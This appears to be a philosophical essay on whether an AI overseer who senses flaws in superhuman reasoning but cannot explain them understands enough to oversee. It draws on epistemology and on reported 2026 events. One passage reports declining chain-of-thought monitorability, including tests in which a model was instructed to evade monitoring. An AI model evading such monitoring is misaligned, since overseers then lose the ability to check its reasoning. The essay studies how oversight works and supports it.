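# Calibrated Intuition and Understanding in the Oversight of AI

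## The overseer who senses errors but cannot explain them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means giving a person, the overseer, the job of monitoring an AI system's work and the power to stop it, reject it or pass it to someone else. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Oversight depends on the overseer's ability to tell good work from bad. Usually she can because she understands the work. A senior engineer who checks a junior colleague's calculation could have done it herself, and when she rejects it she can point to the wrong line.

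AI systems now produce some reasoning that is superhuman relative to the people checking it, who could not have written it and cannot follow it step by step. Some people can reliably sense that something is wrong without being able to say what. A mechanic, for example, may dislike the sound of an engine long before she finds the fault. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have reason to disagree about whether an overseer with only this ability understands enough to do the job.

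### A thousand pieces of reasoning

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 pieces of AI reasoning, each too complex for her to follow. Twenty contain a serious flaw, and a test identifies them only after her review. As she reads, she senses that the reasoning in 65 of the pieces has gone wrong, but she cannot point to a bad step or name a type of mistake in any of them. Sixteen of those 65 turn out to be flawed.

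| | Seriously flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Passed | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

She raises an alarm on 16 of the 20 flawed pieces, a hit rate of 80%, and on 49 of the 980 sound pieces, a false-alarm rate of 5%. About 25% of her alarms (16 of 65) are correct, and about 0.4% of the pieces she passes (4 of 935) are flawed.

An overseer whose alarms are wrong three times out of four can still be good at detecting flaws. Most of her alarms are false because the base rate of flawed pieces is only 2%. Sound pieces outnumber flawed ones by 49 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. She flags 80% of flawed pieces and 5% of sound ones, which makes an alarm sixteen times as likely on a flawed piece as on a sound one. An alarm therefore raises the odds that a piece is flawed from 1:49 to 16:49, a probability of 16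 in 65. Among 65 pieces she flags, about 16 will be flawed, compared with one or two among 65 pieces picked at random.

How often her alarms are right depends on how common flaws are. If 200 of the 1,000 pieces were flawed and her detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, she would raise 160 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so 80% of her alarms would be right. If only 2 were flawed, she would raise about 50 false alarms and one or two correct ones.

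### Calibration and discrimination

The example involves two separate qualities, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the overseer's ability to tell flawed pieces from sound ones, regardless of how confident she is, and her hit rate and false-alarm rate measure it. Calibration is how closely confidence matches frequency. For example, about 25% of the cases that a calibrated person judges 25% likely to be wrong are wrong.

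If she says "one chance in four" at each alarm, she is calibrated about her alarms. To be calibrated across the whole batch, she would also have to give each piece she passes about a 0.4% chance of being flawed. If she instead says "nine in ten" at each alarm, about 58 of the 65 pieces she flags should be flawed, but only 16 are, so she is badly overconfident. Her discrimination is unchanged, though, because she still flags the same pieces, catching the same 16 flawed ones and missing the same four.

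A colleague can also be calibrated without being able to tell flawed pieces from sound ones, which is useless for this job. Since 2% of the 1,000 pieces are flawed, a colleague who gives every piece a 2% chance of being flawed is perfectly calibrated, but his estimates don't help anyone find the flawed ones.

How much calibration matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Where an independent test exists and someone has time to run it on every flagged piece, the arrangement needs little more than discrimination: 65 tests find sixteen of the twenty flaws, whereas testing every piece would take 1,000. Where nobody can run such a test, a veto, meaning a decision to stop or reject a piece, has to rest on the alarm alone. These unexplained vetoes block about three sound pieces for every flawed one, so they are worthwhile only if letting a flawed piece through is more than about three times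 as bad as losing a sound one. An overseer who believed herself right nine times in ten would veto too often, even where losing a sound piece was several times as bad as letting a flawed one through.

All of these figures are assumed, and real overseers may do much worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that people who review only outputs will miss errors. They also cite research in which long use of AI weakened people's vigilance and the pattern recognition they need to notice abnormalities. This is a position paper, and they describe some of the evidence as early. But if they are right, the work of oversight can itself lower an overseer's 80% hit rate, and a figure measured in her first month may be out of date by her second year.

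### What oversight requires

Whether the woman in the example provides real oversight depends on what oversight is. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing does not provide it.
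- Epistemic access is "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation".
- Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Someone whose mind cannot help wandering during a dull shift spent watching self-driving vehicles lacks it.
- Fitting intentions are, roughly, a real wish to reduce the risk.

The overseer in the example meets three of these. Her flag halts a piece of reasoning, she is alert and free to act, and she wants to catch the flaws. The dispute is about whether she has epistemic access.

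Sterz and colleagues' explanation of that condition supports both sides to some extent. They allow an overseer to be unsure or even ignorant about parts of her situation, provided that she knows enough to achieve her objectives. Suppose her objective is to reduce risk. If the pieces she flags go no further, she cuts the number of flawed pieces in use from twenty to four. She also knows that stopping a flagged piece reduces the risk. On this reading, she knows enough to achieve her objective.

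But they also say that an overseer will need, among other things, a sufficient understanding of what the system is doing, which risks and benefits there are, and which effects an intervention will have. She has little of that. It is also unclear whether she *knows* a risk is present when an alarm comes, since three out of four alarms are false. An alarm does give her grounds for thinking a flaw is about twelve times as likely as usual. The phrase "sufficient knowledge" leaves open whether well-founded suspicion can take the place of knowledge.

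Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. The overseer in the example has fitting intentions, so on their view she is effective exactly when she is morally responsible. If she lacks epistemic access, she is therefore neither effective nor to blame for the four flawed pieces she let through. Someone who defends her competence has to accept that she can be blamed for them.

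### Three demands on one person

People want more from an overseer than effectiveness at reducing risk. They may also want accountability, which means she must explain and justify her conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. And they may want correctability, the degree to which errors can be stopped, repaired and kept from recurring.

Writers on oversight already distinguish risk reduction from accountability. Sterz and colleagues treat accountability as a separate objective and leave it aside, though they see no inherent conflict between the two. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines oversight as monitoring and intervening to reduce risk sufficiently, and a legal scholar's talk in the same report lists accountability as a separate aim. The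 talk also treats correcting an inaccurate result and pressing a stop button as different kinds of intervention, which matters for an overseer who can do only one of them.

The overseer in the example meets the three demands unequally. Her effectiveness can be shown with numbers. On accountability, suppose the team behind one of the 49 sound pieces asks why she blocked it. She can answer that about one in four of her alarms is right, which is far better than chance. That record supports a general policy of acting on her alarms, but the team learns nothing about their own piece, because she would give the same answer for each of the other 64. On correctability, her veto keeps a flawed piece out of use, but somebody else has to find the fault before anyone can fix the piece or stop the system from repeating the mistake.

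An overseer can also explain his decisions and still miss errors. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 pieces and writes a careful, honest rationale for each has fully accounted for his conduct, but he has let through twenty flawed pieces.

### Reasoning that overseers could not follow in 2026

Until recently the example would have been mostly hypothetical. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, that an unreleased model had written. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By late November such versions covered about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos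 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers had to judge the rest from the text. Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. He was reacting to the writing, and an expert can dislike the prose of a paper whose mathematics is sound.

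Errors came to light quickly. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error and revised fourteen others. OpenAI said that its own audit had found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's account credits experts whose affiliation it does not give. The sign error was in one paper and undermined two others that depended on it. An overseer who sensed an error in the first paper but could not explain it would have had no reason to question the other two.

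A computer check does not remove the difficulty either. Later in October OpenAI announced a partial solution to the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Five physicists examined the claim, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, as quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Peter Woit (2026) replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that their assessments mostly compared the code with the written claims, and he denies that the result solves half of the prize problem. The physicists were better placed than the overseer in the example, because they could say exactly why they were confident.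 They still accepted a proof whose argument they did not fully follow, and the remaining dispute was over what it had proved.

Mathematical difficulty is one obstacle. Another is that the reasoning on the page may be a poor record of what the model did. Developers monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the accompanying documentation reported "a substantial decrease" in how well such reading works, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI said its evidence came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, but it expects the trend to continue. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, concludes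 from two admittedly imperfect proxies that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they grow more intelligent. This is a harder case than the one with the thousand pieces, where the flaw is at least on the page and a trained sense might respond to it. If the text leaves out the reasoning that matters, the overseer may have nothing to respond to.

### Four positions

People who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about whether the overseer understands enough, and they divide into four positions.

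- **Understanding as the grasp of explanations:** to understand a piece of reasoning is to see how its conclusion depends on its steps, so an overseer who cannot say what is wrong does not understand it, however often she is right.
- **Knowing-how as intelligence:** picking out flawed reasoning is a skilled performance, and the skill is itself a form of understanding even when its owner cannot put it into words.
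- **Reliability as sufficient:** an overseer is like a detector with a known hit rate and false-alarm rate, and if those rates are good enough for the task, she needs no further understanding.
- **Oversight as a duty to give reasons:** an overseer owes the people whom her decisions affect grounds that they can examine and contest, and a good record does not discharge that debt.

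## The view that understanding means grasping explanations

*Understanding in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a student who memorises facts from a textbook and may know a great deal but understand very little. The example shows why many philosophers take understanding to be more than a store of knowledge. To understand something, a person has to see how the facts connect, and in particular which of them hold because of which others. By that standard, the overseer does not understand the failure in a flawed piece, because she cannot see where its conclusion fails to follow from its steps.

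But philosophers disagree about what the connections are and what it takes to grasp them, so whether she understands may depend on the account.

### Three accounts of understanding

The oldest account, which goes back at least to Aristotle, holds that to understand why something happened is to know its cause. The philosopher Peter Lipton wrote that moving from knowing that a thing is so to understanding why requires only knowledge of causes, not "superknowledge". Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, defends this idea against an objection from Duncan Pritchard. A family comes home to find its house burned down. The fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the boy believes it. He now knows the cause, but Pritchard denies that he understands why the house burned down, because he has no conception of how bad wiring could start a fire.

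Grimm answers that there are two ways of knowing a cause. The boy may simply accept what the chief tells him, or he may see that the fire depended on the wiring, so that with sound wires the house would still be standing. He understands only if he sees this dependence. He can then answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?", and the more of them he can answer, the better he understands.

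Grimm extends the account from causes in the ordinary sense to any case where one thing depends on another, including reasoning, where a conclusion depends on its premises but is not caused by them in the ordinary sense. In his arithmetic example, someone who trusts a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293 knows the sum. If a friend tells her that it could not have come out otherwise, she knows that too, but she still has not seen it for herself. The overseer is in much the same position when she flags a piece of reasoning, except that the calculator is nearly always right and her alarms are wrong three times in four.

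Jonathan Kvanvig treats coherence as central to understanding. On his account, a person understands a subject when she grasps the explanatory and conceptual connections among the pieces of information that make it up. The central pieces must be true and fit her evidence, but how she got that evidence hardly matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes his most extreme example, a reader with dyslexia who opens a history of the Comanche full of errors and miraculously misreads every error as the truth. Kvanvig holds that this reader can come to understand the subject. Grimm and Pritchard, among others, find it implausible that anyone could gain understanding through such luck.

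The overseer lacks understanding on both Kvanvig's view and his critics'. Her strongest claim to it is that her alarms are reliably linked to real flaws, but Kvanvig counts that kind of link towards knowledge and thinks understanding depends on how the information fits together. His critics do require a reliable source, but they also require an accurate grasp of the connections, and her alarm comes with no connections to grasp.

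Alison Hills describes understanding why something is so as a kind of control over the relation between a fact and the reason for it. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, and that a man believes this because an authority he trusts told him. When asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, he has no answer. He has the right reason but cannot apply it to other cases, so Hills denies that he understands why eating meat is wrong.

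### Testing the overseer on Hills's abilities

Hills breaks this control down into six abilities. Suppose that, of the sixteen flawed pieces the overseer flagged, one fails because step 40 divides by a quantity that can equal zero, and another fails because it takes the logarithm of a quantity that can equal zero. The table shows how she does on each ability when she flags the pieces, before anyone has found either flaw.

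| Ability | Does the overseer have it? |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why the first piece fails | Probably, since the flaw is a simple one |
| Explain the failure in her own words | No |
| Infer from the division that the piece fails, or probably does | Yes, if somebody points the division out |
| Make the matching inference about the second piece from its logarithm | Yes, on the same condition |
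| Name the division, given only that the first piece fails | No |
| Name the logarithm, given only that the second piece fails | No |

On the plainest reading of Hills, understanding requires all six abilities, so the overseer does not understand. But she can work forwards from a reason once she has it. She has trouble only in working back from the failure to the reason, as a reviewer does when he points to the wrong line. Once a colleague finds the division and tells her, she may acquire all six abilities in a minute.

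That depends on the flaw being simple. If it lies in how two long stretches of argument fit together, she may be unable to follow even a patient explanation, and then she fails every test, before and after the colleague explains it. Reasoning that is superhuman relative to her could contain either kind of flaw.

Both Pritchard's boy and Hills's meat-eater have the reason but lack the ability to use it. The overseer reaches correct verdicts on new pieces far more often than chance, but she has no reason for any of them. Hills complains that the meat-eater, who defers to others, has no answer when the case changes, but the overseer does have one. So the examples that philosophers use to separate understanding from mere knowledge do not settle whether she understands.

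The chicken-sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex without being able to say how, is a closer match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linda Zagzebski finds it much easier to grant that such a person *knows* a chick's sex than to grant that someone understands the American Civil War while being unable to explain it or describe how its parts relate. On this view, the overseer could have a kind of knowledge and still understand nothing about the flaw. Grimm has since argued that understanding can also be inarticulate, so Zagzebski's intuition is disputed.

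### Four things she might understand

So far the test has been whether she understands why a piece fails. There are at least three other things she could understand, and the answers differ.

She may well understand the subject matter. Philosophers distinguish understanding a subject, such as mechanics or the Civil War, from understanding why some particular thing is so. A physicist who cannot follow a thousand-page proof can still deeply understand the theory it concerns. Kvanvig's account even allows for mistakes, so long as they are peripheral. Her alarms may also come from her understanding of the subject, although the example does not say so, and a person could conceivably acquire the same ability from long exposure to the system's output alone.

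She does not understand why a given piece fails. Moreover, 49 of the 65 pieces she flags are sound, and nobody, however skilled, can understand why an argument fails if it does not fail. When she flags a piece, she cannot tell whether it is one of those 49 or one of the 16 that do fail.

She knows that about 2% of the AI system's pieces contain a serious flaw, but this is a single fact about its output. On Grimm's account, she would understand the system to the extent that she could say how its output would change if, for example, the task grew longer or its developers trained it differently. Reading a thousand pieces might teach her some of this, but in the example she knows little of it. Sterz and colleagues seem to require more, since they hold that an overseer must sufficiently understand what the system is doing.

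She only partly understands her own alarms. She understands how likely an alarm is to be correct, and how that changes with the base rate, but not what sets it off. A psychologist who studied her record might discover that she reacts to abrupt changes of notation, and would then understand her alarms better than she does.

Critics of an overseer who relies on calibrated intuition have a strong case only that she doesn't understand why a particular piece of work fails. Her defenders do best to argue first that she understands the subject matter and that her alarms are valuable. The dispute about oversight then depends on how much of the job requires diagnosing individual pieces of work.

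### The feeling is not the understanding

The overseer might say that when the alarm comes she does, in some way, see that the reasoning is bad. Philosophers of science have long distrusted such reports. Carl Hempel kept talk of understanding out of his theory of explanation partly because a poor explanation can give people a satisfying sense of understanding, as conspiracy theories often do. Henk de Regt allowed later philosophers to take understanding seriously again by distinguishing it from the feeling of understanding, which he argued is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

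The feeling of understanding is not sufficient for understanding, because people can have it and be wrong. Most of us think we know how a helicopter gets its lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but the psychologist Frank Keil finds that we are often badly mistaken. The feeling is not necessary either, since a student might answer every "what if" question about an engine correctly without ever experiencing a moment of insight.

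De Regt was writing about the feeling that things make sense, and an alarm is the feeling that they do not, but the first half of his point applies to both. A reliable feeling is good evidence, but having it is not the same as grasping what it is evidence for. A patient who always gets a fever when she has an infection can learn to trust that sign without understanding anything about infection.

The feeling of understanding, which de Regt did discuss, is a danger in the other 935 pieces, which the overseer passes. They are too complex for her to follow, so any sense that she has followed one is mistaken. Four of them are flawed, and a flaw is likely to get past her in a fluent text that leaves her satisfied.

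### From "she does not understand" to "she cannot oversee"

If the critics are right that she does not understand why any flagged piece fails, it follows that she cannot oversee the system only if oversight requires that understanding. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it does. They think people who hand their reasoning over to AI systems produce better work while their own understanding of it declines, and they want to define the minimum understanding a person needs for their check to be meaningful.

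They call the floor the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least understanding a person in a given field and role needs to do three things: check more than whether an output looks plausible, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when a case has gone past the limits of the task and needs escalating. Strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another.

The minimum understanding required is less than full mastery. A software developer need not remember syntax, but she must be able to reason about the conditions a program has to preserve and the ways it can fail. A doctor may rely on AI for a diagnosis if he can still list candidate diagnoses, spot contradictions and tell when to escalate. Lin and colleagues would test such people without AI assistance, for example by planting bugs in code or errors in a patient's chart.

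The overseer would be good at noticing that a chart contained an error but bad at saying which entry was wrong. Lin and colleagues describe almost exactly this person, a vigilant human who may detect an anomaly early but still be unable to regain control because she cannot work out which assumption failed. In their view, someone who cannot explain unaided why the system produced its output is no longer exercising oversight and has become a convenient person to blame.

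They report no data of their own. They cite earlier work on automation, expertise and learning, and their main figure is a sketch, not based on measurements, in which performance rises and human understanding falls past a critical point. The lack of data matters most for their claim that oversight tends to collapse at a threshold rather than fade gradually. If it fades gradually, an overseer who understands little may still do some good, a possibility the running example raises.

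The inference also has a gap that more data would not close. They define the threshold as the understanding that oversight needs, so saying that the overseer falls below it and therefore does not oversee only repeats the definition, unless something independent shows that all three abilities are necessary. The abilities do not all seem necessary for keeping bad work out of use, since her vetoes already stop most of the flawed pieces. Lin and colleagues write that nobody can meaningfully override a plan she no longer understands. They are right if overriding means putting a better plan in its place, but if it includes holding a piece back, the overseer does it 65 times.

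Whether holding back is enough depends on what happens when the work stops. A mathematical manuscript can wait, but an AI system halfway through adjusting a chemical plant may be dangerous to halt. An overseer who cannot tell what halting it would do needs much of the understanding that Lin and colleagues describe, so their argument is strong for work that may be dangerous to interrupt.

The argument is weaker for superhuman reasoning, which is not quite the problem Lin and colleagues set out to solve. They worry about people who lose an understanding that they once had or could have had, so they recommend practice at reconstructing the system's work. Practice will not help someone reconstruct work she could never have followed. If their threshold for understanding applies here at all, perhaps nobody can reach it. They do allow for roles in which people cannot reach the threshold, and would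 then redesign the interaction, narrow the human role or move responsibility to a team that can handle it.

Lin and colleagues also suggest treating cognitive integrity as spread across a group. That is hard to reconcile with their rule that no ability can make up for the lack of another, unless the rule applies to the group as a whole and lets individual members specialise. An overseer who only raises alarms could then belong to a team that meets the threshold, if a colleague can reconstruct the reasoning. It is unclear how much reconstruction the team would need, because they first say that the threshold does not require full reconstruction, and later that oversight depends on a human being able to replicate the reasoning.

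Their demand for checks that go beyond surface plausibility is harder to reject. If the overseer is reacting to clumsy prose, a system that learns to write smoothly will get past her, and she can't foresee this from an 80% hit rate on last year's output.

### How much understanding is enough

A minimum makes sense only if understanding comes in degrees, and Grimm thinks that it does. A cook who knows that chopping onions is making her eyes water understands why they water. A chemist who can name the sulphur compounds that the knife releases understands better, because he can also predict what would happen with another vegetable that contained them. Grimm sees no reason to deny that the cook understands too. He asks why, if she needs the chemistry, the chemist does not also need the physics underneath it, in which case hardly anybody would understand anything.

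A defender of the overseer can use this reply to say that the overseer understands a flawed piece a little, though less than a reviewer who can point to step 40. But the cook grasps a cause, and so does Pritchard's boy once he sees that sound wiring would have saved the house. The overseer's version of his explanation would be that the house burned down because something went wrong somewhere, which doesn't help answer any question about what would have happened otherwise. Even if understanding comes in degrees, she seems to have no understanding of why the piece fails.

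The idea that understanding comes in degrees helps her more with the subject matter and the system. She may understand both fairly well, and the dispute is over how much the role requires. Daniel Wilkenfeld thinks the answer depends on context. A student in an introductory history class may count as understanding the period there but not in a room full of experts. Adam Carter objects that we should credit the student with understanding in both rooms, but with less among the experts. On either view, someone may understand enough to choose manuscripts for a second look but not enough to sign one off.

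*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* suggests measuring a person's understanding by how far she can control the thing she claims to understand. By that measure the overseer has some understanding, because she controls which pieces go into use. But she can't control whether the next piece contains the same flaw.

### Understanding without explanation

The most direct challenge to the critics came from Lipton, whose remark about superknowledge Grimm set out to defend. In his 2009 essay "Understanding without Explanation", he identifies understanding with the benefits that explanations bring, such as knowledge of causes and of what must be so, and argues that people can get these benefits without the explanation. For example, someone who watches retrograde motion, the apparent backward drift of a planet across the night sky, in a planetarium or on an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar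 system) can gain tacit knowledge of its cause without being able to put it into words.

If Lipton is right, the overseer may understand even if she gives no explanation. Hills's second ability, giving an explanation in one's own words, would then be a common sign of understanding but not a condition of it. The same would be true of articulating the reasons for what the system did, which Lin and colleagues require of her.

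Lipton also argues from proofs of necessity. Galileo asked what would happen if heavy bodies fell faster than light ones and someone tied a light body to a heavy one. The light body should slow the heavy one, yet the pair weighs more than the heavy body alone and so should fall faster. Both cannot be true, so weight cannot affect how fast bodies fall. Lipton thinks that a person who follows this argument gains understanding, although it does not explain why bodies fall as they do. Critics reply that she understands why something *must* be so, which differs from understanding why it *is* so. *Understanding Necessarily and Understanding Actually* partly defends Lipton, but only for certain circumstances.

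A reviewer can be in Galileo's position. If a manuscript's main theorem contradicts an established one, he can be sure that the proof contains an error, and say why it must, without having found the error. But he has an argument and the overseer has none, so this part of Lipton's case does not apply to her. Lipton's orrery example might apply, if her alarm reflects a tacit grasp of how the reasoning fits together. The overseer's case, as described, does not settle whether it does.

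One could test this by altering the pieces. Suppose someone who knows the flaws repairs them in eight of the sixteen pieces, and in the other eight rewrites a harmless step but leaves the flaw. If she is responding to the flaws, her alarm should mostly fade on the repaired pieces and persist on the rest. But even a clean result would not show that she understands the flaws, because, as Emily Sullivan points out, ordinary knowledge already involves this kind of sensitivity. A driver knows that a traffic light is red only if she would have got the colour right had it been different, but that does not mean the driver understands traffic signals.

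A test of tacit understanding would have to check whether the overseer can tell what depends on what. Given three possible repairs to a flawed piece of work, she would have to prefer the one that works. If she were uneasy about one paper, she would have to become uneasy about others that rely on its faulty result, but not about those that merely cite it. Two of the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew relied in this way on a third, which was faulty. If she passed such tests but could not explain any of her answers, Grimm and Lipton would both have good reason to say that she understood. If she failed them, a defender could still count her skill at picking out flawed reasoning as its own kind of understanding, but would need a different account of understanding.

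## The view that knowing how is itself a form of intelligence

The overseer knows how to pick out flawed reasoning, much as another person knows how to swim. Philosophers distinguish knowing-how from knowing-that, which is knowledge of facts. Intellectualists believe that knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that, so a person who knows how to swim knows certain facts about swimming. Anti-intellectualists deny this. If they are right, the overseer's ability may be intelligent in itself, and her defenders need not identify a fact about each piece of flawed reasoning that she knows but cannot put into words.

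### Ryle's distinction

The modern dispute goes back to Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), a presidential address to the Aristotelian Society. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all and still plays badly, because he does not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or cannot see how to apply it. Ryle concluded that no set of truths accounts for the difference between the two players. Clever play is a way of playing, just as a tidy room is one whose furniture is in order, not one with an extra piece of furniture.

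Ryle also says that a girl may cook well without ever having considered a general truth about cooking. He rejects the suggestion that such people know the rules "implicitly", because someone could know rules implicitly and still perform foolishly.

Ryle counted reasoning as a skill of the same sort. A person who knows a rule of inference shows it by drawing valid conclusions and by the "avoidance, detection and correction of fallacies", whether or not she can state the rule. The overseer can only detect fallacies. But Ryle describes someone much like her in a passing remark about conscience. A man who tries to argue himself into some course of action may have a correct "hunch" that his argument is invalid, though he can find no fallacy in it. Ryle does not say where the hunch comes from.

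Most later philosophers have read Ryle as proposing two types of knowledge. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, thinks this misreads him. We can say that a trained puppy knows how to sit on command, or that he knows that he should, and mean the same thing. In her view, Ryle gave "knowing how" and "knowing that" a special sense to deny that people act intelligently only if they first consider a rule or instruction. That narrower claim matters for the overseer because the overseer's critics want a reason behind each alarm.

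### The regress argument

Ryle's main argument is that intellectualism leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out a version with three premises:

- Action: whenever someone does something, she uses her knowledge of how to do it.
- Intellectualism: knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition, meaning something that is true or false.
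- Contemplation: to use her knowledge of a proposition, a person must contemplate it.

Suppose the overseer flags a piece. She uses her knowledge of how to flag flawed pieces. According to intellectualism, this is knowledge of a proposition, so she has to contemplate that proposition. But contemplating is also something she does, so she must know how to contemplate, which means knowing and contemplating a further proposition, and so on without end. She would never flag anything. People do act, so at least one premise is false, and Ryle concludes that it is intellectualism.

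Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson fault the other two premises. Their 2001 paper "Knowing How" revived intellectualism after decades in which hardly anyone seriously threatened Ryle's view, according to Cath's 2019 survey of the debate, *Knowing How*. They point out that people digest food without knowing how to digest it, and that the winner of a fair lottery does not know how to win lotteries. The action premise is therefore plausible only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose knows how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips may not.

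With that restriction, the regress continues only if contemplating a proposition is intentional too, and it need not be. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without setting out to consider that proposition. The premise that using knowledge requires contemplating a proposition is also doubtful. Carl Ginet had observed that a person leaving a room automatically uses his knowledge that the knob opens the door, without putting the thought into words even silently.

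Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replies that digesting is not an action, since a person's digestive system does it for her, and that Ginet's example shows at most that people are not conscious of contemplating anything at the door. They might contemplate unconsciously, and contemplating might still be the sort of thing that people do intentionally. That is possible, but the regress needs an intentional act of contemplation behind every use of knowledge, and Noë gives no reason to believe that there is one.

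This version of the argument therefore seems to fail. But some scholars think Ryle only wanted to show that people can act on their knowledge without first contemplating it, a point his opponents accept.

The other version drops contemplation and assumes only that using knowledge of a proposition requires knowing how to use it. The chess example makes this assumption plausible, because the stupid player has the maxims but does not know how to use them. If an intellectualist says that the player lacks a further proposition, the player would need to know how to use that one too.

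Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, replies that a person can act on factual knowledge without a separate act of applying it. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, who has doubts about other parts of the book, finds the reply convincing. Intellectualists add that if using a fact required further knowing-how, using knowing-how should too, and Ryle would face the same regress.

But something must still apply the right fact at the right moment, and Stanley suggests that automatic mechanisms do this. Ellen Fridland argues in *Problems with Intellectualism* (2013) that this cannot yield an adequate intellectualist account of skill. Choosing the right maxim for the position is a large part of good chess, so it is odd to attribute the choice to an unintelligent mechanism. Brian Weatherson has also revived the regress argument without relying on intentional action, since a driver who remembers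 to check her blind spot acts intelligently even if she never set out to remember. Cath regards the matter as still contested.

Ryle borrowed another regress from Lewis Carroll, the one most relevant to the overseer. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this but still cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher could keep adding truths forever without helping, because the pupil lacks the ability to move from one truth to another.

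The reviewer who points to a division by zero at step 40 has that ability. He can cite a rule to explain why the division ruins the proof, and perhaps another to explain why that rule applies, but eventually he has to see that a rule applies without citing another. The critics therefore cannot demand a stated reason for every judgement. But the reviewer can give reasons up to a point that other trained people can see for themselves, so the critics can still ask why the overseer states none.

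### Facts that do not teach anyone to swim

Ryle's chess example also suggests a simpler objection, that no amount of factual knowledge is enough for knowing how. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right. He now knows a fact that answers the question of how he could swim, but he may still be unable to swim.

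Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner knows the right fact in the wrong way. He thinks of the swimmer's strokes as something he is watching, whereas a person who knows how to swim thinks of them practically, or under a "practical mode of presentation". Many philosophers find this obscure. John Koethe objected that it relies on the knowing-how it is meant to explain, since it is hard to say what thinking of a stroke practically amounts to, other than knowing how to swim it. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, also argues that the idea cannot solve the problem.

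Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify practical modes of presentation by comparing them to computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that the machine can carry out. Similarly, someone who represents a task practically represents it through instructions she can already execute, so she can perform the task. The comparison makes the idea clearer, but it assumes the ability to perform the basic operations, and an anti-intellectualist will say that this ability was what needed explaining.

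Stanley later tried to explain this case without practical modes of presentation. He suggests that the instructor's sentence is true only of what the beginner could do after training, and that to know how to swim, the beginner must know of a way he could swim as he is now. Ephraim Glick objects with the example of Mary, a skilled swimmer who forgets how she swims, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown.

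A colleague who sat beside the overseer for a week would be in much the same position. He could watch her flag pieces and correctly believe that this is a way to find flaws, but he would not be able to find them himself. Ryle would say he lacks her ability, and Stanley and Williamson would say he does not know the relevant fact in a practical way. Neither side thinks she could give him the skill just by telling him about it.

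### What an expert can put into words

Ryle wrote that in disciplines such as mathematics and tactics, experts "cannot tell us what they know" and can only show it. Michael Devitt and Charles Wallis, later opponents of intellectualism, turned this into an argument. They hold that factual knowledge has to be explicit, either consciously represented or encoded in a language-like form. The knowledge behind a skill often is not explicit, so they conclude that it is not factual knowledge.

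Stanley answers that being unable to describe a skill is not part of having it. Some physicians who are good at a procedure describe it badly, and others describe it very well. Factual knowledge does not always come with a description either. As Stanley and Williamson (2017) write in *Skill*, "Not all propositional knowledge is discursive knowledge." An expert who cannot describe her technique can still perform it and say "this is the way", which is true or false. Stanley compares this to memories of one's own past. A man who remembers that he was in Jena last month has to use a word like "I" to express what he remembers, but he still knows a fact.

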